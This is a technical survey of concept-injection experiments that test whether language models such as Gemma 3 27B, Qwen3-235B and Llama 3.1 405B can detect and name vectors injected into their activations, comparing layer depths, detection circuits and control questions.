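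At layer 37, Gemma detected 38.2% of injections. The share of detections in which it correctly named the concept ranged from about 47% for concepts it rarely detected to 66% for those it almost always detected. This implies it both detected and named the concept in roughly 18 to 25% of all trials, close to Opus 4.1's rate.

Detection rates vary widely between concepts. Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time, including "garlic" and "chocolate", and never detected 63 others, including "irony", "silk" and "mirrors". Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The layer at which average detection peaks may therefore depend on the list of words tested, although neither study reports a separate peak for each kind of concept.

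Gemma gave no false positives in this test, but that result depends on the trial number in the prompt. The test used numbers from 1 to 10. With some higher numbers, the model claimed detections when nothing had been injected, and "Trial 30" reliably made it report a thought about apples. Detection rates also mean little without control trials. The pretrained version of Gemma, before chat training, claimed a detection on about 40% of injected trials, slightly more often than the chat model, but also on 42.3% of control trials.

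Layer 37 is just above layers 30 to 35, where Kumaran and colleagues found that adding a confidence vector at the answering token changed the same model's ratings most. In both cases, about 25 to 32 layers remained after the injection. The tasks and vectors differ too much for this to establish a common reporting stage, but the agreement is easier to interpret than one between two different models.

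### Why naming is easy late and detection is not

An injection near the output can raise the score of a word almost directly. If we ignore the remaining layers and the final rescaling, adding $\alpha v$ changes the score of a word $w$ by

$$\Delta z_w = \alpha\, (u_w \cdot v)$$

where $u_w$ is the row of the output matrix for that word. Suppose that a late bread vector raises the score of "bread" by 6 and leaves "Yes" and "No" unchanged. After the prefilled words "The thought is about", the model has to produce a topic. If "bread" was 4 points behind the leading topic before the injection, it is now 2 points ahead, and the model names it. No layer has had to register that anything unusual happened.

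Without the prefilled words, the model must first choose between "Yes" and "No". If "No" is normally 5 points ahead, it stays 5 points ahead, because the bread vector by itself doesn't raise the score for "Yes". To get a "Yes", some layer above the injection must respond to the mismatch between the added concept and the rest of the conversation, then turn that response into a higher score for "Yes". In Gemma, the most important block for this step is at layer 45, so it can't respond to a concept injected above that layer.

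Macar and colleagues found that rotating the vectors of rarely detected concepts towards the nearest output words didn't raise Gemma's detection rate. They also measured how strongly each concept's vector at layer 37 raised the score of the concept's own name. This correlated only modestly with how often Gemma detected the concept (rank correlation 0.37).

Continued injection also helps the model name the concept, because the vector pushes towards the word at every token the model writes. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested how much this matters by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt in Qwen3-235B. Mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections from layer 50 upwards, while detection hardly changed.

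### Other models peak elsewhere

Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers, and Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126. Detection peaked at layer 30 in both models. Correct naming also peaked at layer 30 in Llama, but in Qwen it peaked at layer 70, an even wider gap between detection and naming than in Gemma.

*The Logit Experiment* compares the scores of YES and NO before the model writes anything, so there are no answers to grade. It does this for the question about an injected thought and for factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether the Earth is flat. The introspection score is the shift towards YES on the first question minus the shift on the factual ones. It peaked at 28% of the depth in an 8-billion-parameter model and at 55% in a 14-billion-parameter one. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it peaked at 14% of the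 depth, where it was only slightly above zero. Averaged over all layers, strengths and concepts, the score was negative in all three models, so these peaks occur in profiles that show little or no detection beyond a general shift towards YES.

The table also includes Hahami and colleagues' sweep of Llama-3.1-8B, in which the model had to pick which sentence had received an injection. It leaves out the 64-layer Qwen model studied by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who injected at 22 layers at once.

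| Model | Layers tried | Best layer (relative depth) | Strength | Detected | Detected and named | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | bottom to top | about 0.67 | 2 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Other Claude models | bottom to top | mostly above 0.5, some broad | best of 1 to 8 | – | up to about 20% | 0 of 100 in released versions |
| Gemma 3 27B | across all 62 | 37 (0.60), both together | 4 | 38.2% | about 18–25% | 0% |
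| Qwen3-235B, detection | 20 to 90 of 94 | 30 (0.32) | average of 3.5 to 6 | 53.9% | – | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B, naming | 20 to 90 of 94 | 70 (0.74) | average of 3.5 to 6 | – | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20 to 90 of 126 | 30 (0.24) | average of 7 to 10 | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| 8B model, scores only | several of 36 | 10 (0.28) | average of 3.5 to 6 | – | – | – |
| 14B model, scores only | several of 40 | 22 (0.55) | average of 3.5 to 6 | – | – | – |
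| 32B model, scores only | several of 64 | 9 (0.14), barely above zero | average of 3.5 to 6 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choice of sentence | several of 32 | below 11 (under 0.34) | varied | – | – | – |

The percentages don't all have the same denominator. Lindsey counts an incoherent reply as a failure, as do Macar and colleagues, while Lederman and Mahowald leave it out. If 40 of 100 replies are incoherent and 12 of the rest claim a detection, the first method gives 12% and the second 20%. The difference is largest where injection makes the most replies incoherent. Qwen's coherence dropped sharply for injections at layers 65 to 75, where its naming rate peaked, so the 13.9% covers only the coherent replies.

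The lowest detection rates in these profiles are also hard to interpret because there were few control trials. Llama gave no false positives in 50 trials, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 6%. Its lowest detection rate, 4.3% at layer 70, is therefore compatible with no detection. The early peaks are far above 6%. They also exceeded the rate at which the injected models said yes to several similar questions whose answer is obviously no, but the detection rates at many other layers did not.

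The best injection depth depends on what is measured, even within one model. In Lederman and Mahowald's results for Qwen3-235B, detection was best at layer 30 and naming at layer 70. Macar and colleagues compared prompts at layer 75 of the same model, where Lederman and Mahowald found a detection rate of only 22.7%. For OLMo-3.1-32B, Macar and colleagues mainly used layer 25 of 64, a relative depth of 0.39. After preference training, the model's detection rate at that layer was about 10 percentage points above its false-positive rate.

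A shortage of layers above the injection does not easily explain the results for Llama 3.1 405B. Detection was lowest for injections at layer 70, which still has 56 layers above it, while 25 layers above the injection were enough for Gemma's best combined result. Relative depth doesn't explain the results either, since layer 70 of 126 is at 0.56, close to Gemma's best depth. The injection strengths used for Llama may have suited its lower layers better. The position of Llama's peak is also uncertain because the injection layers were ten apart, and nobody injected into its top 36 layers.

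### What else can move the peak

Most of these sweeps share the problem noted earlier in Lindsey's. They extract each vector from the layer where they inject it, so the vector's quality changes along with the injection depth. Lindsey also takes the vector from the token just before the model starts to talk about bread, so a vector from a late layer probably reflects the words the model is about to produce as well as the concept. This would help to explain why late injections make a model mention the concept without reporting that it was injected.

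An experimenter could partly separate the effects of vector quality and injection depth by extracting vectors at several layers and injecting each of them at every layer. Vector quality would be the main factor if vectors from layer 37 produced the most reports wherever they were injected, while injection depth would matter more if injecting at layer 37 worked best whatever the vector's source. The separation would only be partial because layers can store the same concept in different coordinates, so a vector from layer 40 might have no meaning at layer 10.

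The strength is also hard to compare across depths. A more meaningful quantity than $\alpha$ would be the length of the added vector relative to that of the activation it changes:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\alpha\,\lVert v_\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}$$

Suppose that at layer 10 the activation has length 100 and the bread vector has length 10, while at layer 40 the lengths are 400 and 160. At strength 4, the added vector is 40% as long as the activation at layer 10 but 160% as long at layer 40. The same strength might therefore be too weak to notice at layer 10 and strong enough to garble the reply at layer 40. For the same reason, strength 2 in Claude and strength 9 in Llama can't be compared directly. In Gemma at layer 37, the vectors had an average length of 4,664, so strength 4 added a vector about 18,700 long. We would also need the activation's length to judge how large a disturbance this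 is.

Trying several strengths at every layer and keeping the best one reduces this problem. Averaging over a fixed range of strengths, as Lederman and Mahowald do, favours the depths where those strengths happen to work best. Equalising $r_\ell$ wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because detection depends on a vector's direction as well as its length. Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then on just 9 of 100 trials. Among Gemma's 500 concepts, those with longer vectors were, if anything, slightly harder to detect.

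Finally, an early injection passes through more layers than a late one. The extra layers can give the model more steps to detect the concept and prepare an answer, but they can also weaken the vector, as Hahami and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, or turn it into something else. If a 62-layer model rarely reports concepts injected at layer 5, the vector may have faded before it reached the layers that could respond to it, whereas a vector injected at layer 55 may have entered after those layers. Measuring how much of the vector remains at each later layer would help to distinguish these cases, since only the early injection would have faded.

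## What happens in the layers between the injection and the report?

Macar and colleagues traced the computation from an injection at layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B to the word "Yes". It mostly switches off a default "No". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues followed the "yes" through the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and found that it forms late and usually fades before the output.

### The layer that matters most in Gemma

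At each layer above the injection, Macar and colleagues replaced one block's output with its average output in runs without an injection. Replacing the MLP output at layer 45 reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. That MLP block was also the only one that clearly raised detection when they copied its output from a run with an injection into one without an injection.

Replacing a whole attention block had little effect. Attention could still matter, because several blocks might perform the same function and compensate when one is replaced. The injected vector is also present at the answering token, so no attention head has to copy it from an earlier token.

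Layer 45 was still the most important when the injection moved from layer 37 to layer 29, which doubled the distance between them from 8 layers to 16. The depth at which Gemma responds to an injection seems to depend much more on where the relevant block sits than on how many layers have passed since the injection. If so, counting the layers between an injection and the resulting "Yes" would overstate how many the model needs.

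### Gates and evidence carriers

To see what the MLP blocks compute, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature $f$ has an activation $a_f$ and adds a fixed direction $d_f$ to the residual stream. Its direct push towards "Yes" over "No" is

$$\text{push}(f) = a_f\; d_f \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})$$

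where $u$ is a word's row in the output matrix. Macar and colleagues took the 200 features with the most negative push as candidate "gates". These lie mainly in layers 45 to 61. In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate, at layer 45, is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "a strict no-no".

This gate is most active in runs without an injection. Its activation falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector is added or subtracted. A single feature that reads the injected direction can't do this, because if adding the vector lowers its activation, subtracting the vector raises it. Other features, which Macar and colleagues call "evidence carriers", must first detect the injection. Each one becomes more active as the injection pushes further in its preferred direction, and together they suppress the gates.

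A toy version needs two carriers and one gate. Let $s$ be the injection strength, negative if the vector is subtracted:

$$c_+ = \max(0, s), \qquad c_- = \max(0, -s), \qquad g = \max(0,\ 5 - c_+ - c_-)$$

Suppose "Yes" would lead "No" by 2 if the gate were off, and the gate lowers this lead by $g$. Without an injection, $g$ is 5, so the lead is −3 and the model answers "No". At a strength of 4 or −4, $g$ drops to 1, so the lead is +1 and the model answers "Yes", even though nothing in this circuit pushes towards "Yes". At a strength of 1, $g$ is still 4, so the lead is −2 and the model answers "No".

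The carriers number in the hundreds of thousands and are most common at layer 38, immediately after the injection. Some are specific to a subject, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections or informal transitions. When the experimenters reset the carriers to their clean values, the top-ranked gate's activation roughly doubled for all six concepts examined. It barely changed when they reset features that were only weakly linked to the gate.

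A separate test also suggests that detection doesn't depend on one "yes" direction. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected fairly often, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and tested injections of the difference and of its negative. If detection depended on a single direction, Gemma could detect at most one of the two. It detected both in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 3.2% for pairs of rarely detected concepts.

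By layer 45, the activations also contain something that the concept vectors lack. The researchers took the average difference between detected and rarely detected concepts at layers 37 and 45, and added each to Gemma's activations on ordinary prompts. Both made Gemma's replies more assertive, but only the difference from layer 45 made them more surprised. The layers in between may therefore have added a signal that something is unusual.

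### How strong is the causal evidence?

Macar and colleagues "ablated" the gates, which are features that favour "No", by setting them to their values in clean runs rather than to zero. This turned the gates back on, so detection fell.

| Change to the model | Detection | Naming after a prefilled "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-45 MLP output set to its clean average | 39.0% → 24.2% | – |
| Top gates set to clean values | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
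| 441,000 carriers set to clean values | 38.6% → 13.8% | 57.7% → 38.3% |
| Clean run, gates set to injected values | up to 25.1% | – |
| Clean run, carriers set to injected values | up to about 10.5% | – |

The drop to 10.1% is partly built into the method. Macar and colleagues selected the gates for pushing towards "No", so turning them back on was bound to make "Yes" less likely. But resetting the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "Yes" made no clear difference, though it should have lowered detection in the same way. The runs without an injection are even more convincing, because changing only the gates made Gemma report an injection in up to a quarter of them.

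The evidence for the carriers' role is weaker. Resetting 441,000 features undoes much of what the injection changed, so detection would probably fall even if the carriers had no special role. The effect on the gate, which was tested against a control, is better evidence that the carriers belong to the circuit.

The circuit also leaves most of the variation between concepts unexplained. The top-ranked gate tended to be less active for concepts that Gemma detected more often, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. That gate alone can't explain why Gemma always detects "garlic" and never detects "silk".

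### Naming takes a different route

Turning the gates back on removed about three-quarters of the detections but only a fifth of the correct names. The model could still use the injected concept when the prefilled reply required it. Resetting the carriers hurt naming more, as expected if some of them represent the concept itself. Macar and colleagues conclude that naming relies on mechanisms in later layers that are largely separate from those for detection. They did not trace the naming mechanisms in the same detail.

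Naming the injected concept may also take more than one forward pass. Lederman and Mahowald measured when each part of the report appeared in Qwen3-235B's replies. The first token often showed whether the model would report an injection, and wrong names came about 12 words into the reply. Correct names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. The injection continued while the model wrote, so its effect could build up over dozens of passes. A trace of the layers at the first answering token would miss most of that process.

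### A "yes" that forms late in Qwen

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected at layers 21 to 42 during a scripted first exchange and switched the injection off before asking about it. They wrote the start of the reply, "The answer is", and used the logit lens to read the predicted next word at every layer. The lens reading combined several spellings of "yes" and its Chinese equivalent.

The "yes" appeared at about layer 48 and faded in the last two or three layers. After an injection, its probability under the lens peaked at close to 100% around layers 58 to 62. With the plain prompt, the injection raised the output probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document arguing that models can introspect, the output probability was 39.9% after an injection, compared with 0.8% in clean runs.

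The trace could have reached the answering token at almost any layer from 22 upwards, so the six layers between 42 and 48 don't measure processing time.

### Which concept was it?

In a second test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. The order changed between trials, and the answer was a digit, so a tendency to say "bread" would not help. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured how much the answer revealed about the injection with mutual information:

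$$\text{MI} = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{injected concept})$$

The first term is the uncertainty, in bits, about which concept the model will choose. The second is the uncertainty about that choice that remains once we know which concept was injected. With nine equally likely concepts, a model that always chose the injected one would score $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. A model that always chose "programming" would score 0, even though it would be right on every programming trial.

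Concept information peaked at layers 61 to 62 and then dropped. The peak was 0.61 bits with the plain prompt and 1.05 bits with the document. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The highest value across 24 prompts was 1.66 bits. The table gives some results at layer 62 with the document.

| Injected concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average, whatever was injected |
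|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Programming's near-perfect score is due in large part to the model often choosing it even when it was not injected. Love scored much lower but showed a clearer signal, since the model chose it eight times as often when it was injected as when it was not. Bread showed no signal.

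Smaller replications on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have 80 layers each, used injections at layers 26 to 53. Concept information peaked at layer 78 in both models, at 0.92 and 1.19 bits respectively, then weakened. In the 32-billion-parameter model, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve naming (a correlation of 0.68), which suggests a shared ability and fits poorly with the separate mechanisms in Gemma. The correlation was weak and not significant in the two larger models, so it remains unclear whether detection and naming rely on a shared ability.

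### Reading layer and injection layer

These traces are report profiles, so a peak near layer 60 means that the layers below have finished building the answer. It doesn't mean that layer 60 is a good place to inject a concept. Evidence for that would be a late peak in an injection profile, which means that the few layers above the injection are enough to produce an answer.

In Gemma, combined detection and naming were best for injections at layer 37, but the gates that determine the answer are later, at layers 45 to 61. An injection at layer 60 would come after nearly all of these gates.

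### Do the last layers suppress the report?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe the late weakening as suppression. They suggest that chat training, pretraining text or the strangeness of the question might cause it, but they tested none of these. Alternatively, there may have been no report at layer 60 to suppress, and the logit lens may have made an unfinished answer look finished.

At the last layer the lens reproduces the model's real output exactly, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* confirmed for each of its prompts, so only the earlier reading of nearly 100% is in doubt. Part of that reading could come from the lens applying the final rescaling too early. If the last layers add a lot of unrelated content, rescaling after them shrinks the lead of "yes" over "no", which could bring 99% down towards 50%. But rescaling can't put "no" ahead, and with the plain prompt "no" finishes far ahead,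 so some late block must add something that favours "no" over "yes".

That block might lower the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by the same amount in every run, with or without an injection. Suppose that at layer 60 the logit of "yes" is 5 above that of "no" after an injection, and 3 below it in a clean run. If the last layers lower this difference by 10 in both runs, it becomes −5 after the injection and −13 in the clean run. The probability of "yes" after an injection then falls from 99% to under 1%, so a plot of probabilities would show the signal vanishing, even though the two runs still differ by 8 logits.

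The published outputs allow a rough check. With the plain prompt, 0.2% and 0.3% correspond to leads only about 0.4 apart. With the document, 0.8% and 39.9% are about 4.4 apart. A uniform push towards "no" therefore can't explain the plain-prompt result unless the two runs were already close at layer 60. (These are averages over concepts that behave very differently, so the figures are only approximate.)

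Lederman and Mahowald avoid this problem by dividing the probability of "yes" by that of "no" and comparing the ratio with runs without injection. In the middle layers of Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, injection often raised the ratio 10 to 1,000 times, and late layers lowered it again. Injection lowered the ratio on ordinary questions whose answer is no, so the rise is not a general drift towards "yes". However, they plotted only trials on which the model finally denied an injection. Selecting those trials almost guarantees that the ratio ends low, so the middle-layer rise is better evidence than the late fall. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not select trials by their outcome.

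A reluctance to claim introspection probably doesn't explain the late loss of concept information. In that test the answer was a digit, and the calculation left out the option "no injection", so a push towards "no" would not reduce the score. The peak also came two layers before the last in all three models, at layer 62 of 64 or layer 78 of 80. This suggests that the last two layers do something more general to the output. Late layers also lower the scores of particular words in ordinary tasks, such as the character counts in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* and the forbidden words in *Semantic Gravity Wells*.

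Gemma's gates are an obvious candidate for the cause, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call them a plausible counterpart, but the depths only partly match. The top-ranked gate is at a relative depth of 0.73, close to where "yes" first appears in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (0.75) but well before the layers where it fades. Gates nearer the output would fit the fading better.

The last layers probably suppress a "yes" that was forming, but nobody has shown that they do so because it is a claim about the model itself. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* applies the lens before each attention block and each MLP block, so it can trace a drop to one of them. The same method could find the block in Qwen that turns "yes" into "no". Replacing that block's output with its average from unrelated prompts would show whether the model then answers "yes", and whether it also starts wrongly answering "yes" to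 ordinary questions.

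## Does the model report the injected state, or only a disturbed output?

In Gemma, an injection produces a "Yes" mainly by switching off a default "No". Critics of concept injection argue that this could happen without any self-monitoring. Their objection has three premises:

1. A strong injection makes the model less certain of its yes-or-no answers, whatever the question is about.
2. Without an injection, the model answers the detection question with a confident "No".
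3. As the model becomes less certain of "No", "Yes" becomes more likely.

If all three hold, "Yes" becomes more likely after an injection even if no part of the model detects a change. The model may then name the right concept because the vector, which usually stays active while the model writes, makes that word more likely. A simpler version of the objection is that injection pushes every answer towards "Yes".

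### A large shift behind an unchanged answer

The two versions make different predictions about the margin $m$, the lead of "Yes" over "No" in logits. A yes-bias adds a fixed amount $b$ to every margin, while uncertainty shrinks every margin by a fraction $k$:

$$\text{yes-bias: } m' = m + b, \qquad \text{uncertainty: } m' = (1-k)\,m$$

The following invented example shows what uncertainty does with $k = 0.6$.

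| Question | Margin before | Margin after | Chance of "Yes" before | Chance of "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −20 | −8 | about 0% | 0.03% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −5 | −2 | 0.7% | 12% |
| Is the Earth round? | 20 | 8 | about 100% | 99.97% |

The model's answer changed only on the detection question, because its "No" there was weaker to begin with. Counting answers alone would miss the larger shift on the flat Earth question, where the margin moved by 12 logits, compared with only 3 for detection.

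Uncertainty alone can't raise the chance of "Yes" above 50%, because it shrinks the margin between "No" and "Yes" without reversing it. Gemma nearly always reported some concepts, such as "garlic", so something else must have raised the chance of "Yes" above 50% for those concepts.

Hahami and colleagues found that an injection could shift Llama-3.1-8B strongly toward answering "Yes", even on questions unrelated to the injection. Without an injection, "No" led by 3.96 logits when the model was asked whether it detected one. The strongest injection at the first layer shifted the answer 3.19 logits toward "Yes", leaving "No" still ahead. The same injection caused a shift of 3.22 logits on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 logits on average.

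From layer 8 upwards, injections shifted the model's answers to both kinds of question slightly towards "No", so neither formula describes this model at every depth. But the answers to both kinds shifted together throughout, so the model's yes-or-no answers show no sign that it detected the injections.

### Fourteen models at seven depths

An independent replication compared the same two kinds of question in 14 open models from five families. It injected 50 concepts at five strengths and at seven relative depths, from 14% to 100%. The score was again the shift towards "Yes" on the detection question minus the shift on the factual questions.

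The average score was +0.013 logits, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to +0.163. Individual models differed widely, from +4.14 in Qwen 1.7B and +3.27 in Llama 3B to −2.79 in OLMo 7B and −2.83 in Qwen 32B, so the average is a poor estimate of any one model's score. The interval is also misleadingly narrow, because even if the other ten models had all scored zero, an interval based on the variation between models would extend about one logit in each direction.

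The score also depends on how strongly the model favored "No" before injection. In Qwen 32B, "No" led by 2.4 logits on the detection question and by 8.9 on the factual ones. Injection reduced these leads by 0.72 and 3.55 logits, or 30% and 40%. Most of the model's strongly negative score therefore reflects its larger initial lead on the factual questions. A 14-billion-parameter model allows a fairer comparison because its initial leads were almost equal (25.1 and 25.5). Its score was −0.35, which supports the objection.

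In many of the models, the detection and factual shifts rose and fell at the same depths. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the two shifts was 0.40 for injections at 14% of the depth and 0.996 at 97%. An injection near the output leaves few layers that could process the two questions differently, so the objection that the model reports only a disturbed output applies most strongly to late injections.

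Another test named a concept in the detection question and injected either that concept or a very different one. A model that recognised the injected concept should have shifted further towards "Yes" when it matched the named one, but no model showed a significant difference. This suggests that the models didn't recognise the concept at the first answering token. They may still have detected something without identifying it, or needed more tokens to identify it.

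The last test reversed the questions, asking the model either whether this was a control trial or whether the Earth is round. On the second question, a yes-bias would shift answers towards "Yes", whereas uncertainty would shift them towards "No". The averages for individual models were mixed. The pattern was clearer when the questions were sorted by their original margin, because large leads for either answer tended to shrink. That favours uncertainty over a plain yes-bias, although the mixed averages suggest that injection has more than one effect.

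### How well do the existing controls answer the objection?

Lindsey had anticipated that injection might bias Claude toward answering yes to any question. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which Claude normally answered no, and it did not answer yes more often. This rules out a strong bias toward yes, but he counted answers rather than measuring logits, so the logits could still have shifted substantially without changing the answers.

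When Opus 4.1 was asked a vaguer question, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised its rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspective awareness. The increase may not mean that the model was reporting the injected state, because uncertainty would also push the rate towards 50%.

Lindsey also considered that the vector might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and that the model might claim a detection as a way to do so. To test this, he told the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded about as often as usual.

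The results with random vectors are harder to reconcile with the objection. If any disturbance weakened "No", a random vector as long as a concept vector should work about as well, but in Opus 4.1 random vectors had to be much longer and still worked less often. The objection could still hold if later layers damp random directions more than meaningful ones. However, subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding one, and the words that the model then claimed to notice, such as "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern.

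Macar and colleagues tested whether some concept vectors simply contain a "yes" direction. They split each vector into two parts, one along the direction that best separated often-detected concepts from rarely detected ones and the other containing the rest. They then swapped one part at a time between the two groups.

| Vectors | Original detection rate | After exchanging the part along the direction | After exchanging everything else |
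|---|---|---|---|
| Often-detected concepts | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected concepts | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both parts contributed about equally to detection, so no single direction explains it. The separating direction also pointed towards words such as "facts" and away from words such as "confused", so the vectors that work best aren't the ones that represent confusion.

This is good evidence against a yes-bias built into particular vectors, but much weaker evidence against the uncertainty version. A disturbance that weakens "No" could work in many directions and their opposites, and Gemma's gates respond to both. Measuring the gates while an injected Gemma answers "Is the Earth flat?" could test this. If they switch off there too, they respond to disturbance in general and not to a question about the model's own state.

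### Removing the injection before the question

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switched the injection off before asking the model about it, so the injection could disturb the answer only through the stored keys and values. They ran four sets of control questions to check for this disturbance.

| Control questions | Example | Largest change in the chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer clearly no | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | under 0.2 points |
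| Answer clearly yes | Is the Earth a planet? | under 0.2 points |
| No settled answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| Confusing, correct answer no | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |

With the document arguing that models can introspect, injection raised the chance of "yes" on the detection question by 39.1 points. If we take the averages at face value, the margin rose from −4.8 to −0.4.

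Neither a simple bias toward "yes" nor a simple increase in uncertainty fits that change. A bias of 4.4 logits would raise the chance of "yes" on an evenly balanced question from 50% to about 99%, but on the questions with no settled answer it moved by at most 8 percentage points. Uncertainty would have to remove about 91% of the margin between the two answers to explain the result. A factual "No" that led by 10 logits would then lead by only 0.9, and the chance of "yes" would rise to about 29%, but it barely moved on the clearly false questions.

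The confusing questions are a more serious problem because, in several conditions, the answers to them shifted more than the answers to the detection question. The injection could therefore change answers that had nothing to do with introspection, although one of the four questions, "Can you remember our previous conversations?", is also about the model itself. Four questions are too few to tell whether uncertain knowledge, odd wording or some other feature made the answers vulnerable.

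Random noise of the same length as the concept vectors had almost no effect, so the result depended on the direction of the injection. Another vector captured the difference between the model and a version fine-tuned into harmful behaviour. It raised "yes" by 16.6 points on control questions with no settled answer but by only 2.0 on the detection question, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not count this as detection.

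One of their easier prompts asked whether any concept seemed "particularly salient", and injection raised "yes" by 36.2 points without any supporting document. They acknowledge that the model could answer this from the concept's direct effect, without recognising that anyone had interfered with it.

### Questions that resemble the detection question

Because a question about breathing underwater differs from the detection question in almost every way, Lederman and Mahowald tried controls with the detection question's framing as well as ordinary factual ones. On 20 ordinary questions, injection rarely produced a false "yes" in Qwen3-235B or Llama 3.1 405B. The main exception in Qwen was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", for which the rate of false "yes" answers rose to 22.7%.

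Questions closer to the original prompt drew more false yes answers. The researchers told Qwen that on half the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, then injected an unrelated concept and asked whether it could feel any hands. At layer 30 and the highest strength, it said yes 29% of the time. When they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies with an injection, but always said no without one. Both rates were lower than the rate for real injections at the same layer and strength, but they show that a large part of a raw detection rate can come from the question's framing.

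In another control, the injected model read a transcript and judged, with no evidence either way, whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers it answered yes about as often as it did about itself, so detection rates at those layers may not measure self-monitoring at all. It answered yes clearly more often about itself only in some settings, mainly with injections at layers 20 to 35 in Qwen.

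Lederman and Mahowald first took this advantage as evidence of direct access, then lost confidence in that interpretation. The transcript had made the prompt much longer. When they gave the model an equally long prompt about its own injection, its detection rate at early layers was also low. A short prompt about another model produced many more false reports, though often fewer than the question about the model itself. The early peak in Qwen's injection profile therefore depends partly on prompt length.

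### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that their models detect a disturbance without access to its content. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words.

The grading rules weaken one part of this argument. The grader had to accept any related concept as correct, such as "weather" for "lightning", so the guesses marked wrong were bound to look unrelated. But the rules don't explain why so many of those guesses were the same word.

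Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the name of the injected concept. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4, and naming gained more than detection at every layer. It caused no false reports without an injection. This fits a model that first detects a disturbance and then infers a plausible cause. Lederman and Mahowald compare this process to a 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people invent explanations for mental processes they can't observe.

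The multiple-choice test by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues seems to contradict this, because some information about the concept reached the answer after the injection had ended. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the concept can persist and affect a choice without the model recognising it as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and note that information about the concept was highest under prompts where the model detected injections no better than chance.

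Models may not represent the disturbance as internal. Singh and colleagues point out that in the usual design, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Similarly, when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely described the injection as fine-tuning, their main model detected it about as well as when they described it correctly.

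Llama-3.1-8B can still make some distinctions that a general bias does not explain. Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. For strengths 3 and 7 at layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences at layer 2, the model identified the sentence with up to 88% accuracy. A bias towards answering "Yes" would not help the model choose between "SENTENCE 1" and "SENTENCE 2", and moving the injection between sentences cancels out any preference for a position.

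An earlier version of their paper was titled "Feeling the Strength but Not the Source". The tests don't show that the model can identify the injected concept, because the researchers didn't ask it to name one. A fairly simple mechanism might be enough for both tasks. If an injected sentence attracts more attention, the answering token could copy that sentence's number.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) repeated both tests on six models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. All except the smallest beat chance at their best combination of layer and strength. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama chose the right sentence out of ten only 16.8% of the time on average across all the combinations tested, so the ability is limited to a small range of settings.

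### What the injection profile measures

If "Yes" is only a disturbed output, an injection profile shows the depths at which the injected vector best weakens a default "No". The profile is then no evidence that the model can access its internal states, and a factual question with the same initial margin of "No" over "Yes" should produce much the same curve. The yes-or-no profile of Llama-3.1-8B may show only this effect.

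If the model detects anomalies, the profile shows the depths at which a disturbance can still reach the components that respond to it. This reading fits the larger open models best, at the layers where detection clearly exceeds the closely worded controls. But a model's ordinary judgment that a sentence is false is not an anomaly, so the model could form one at a depth where it easily detects injections and still be unable to report it.

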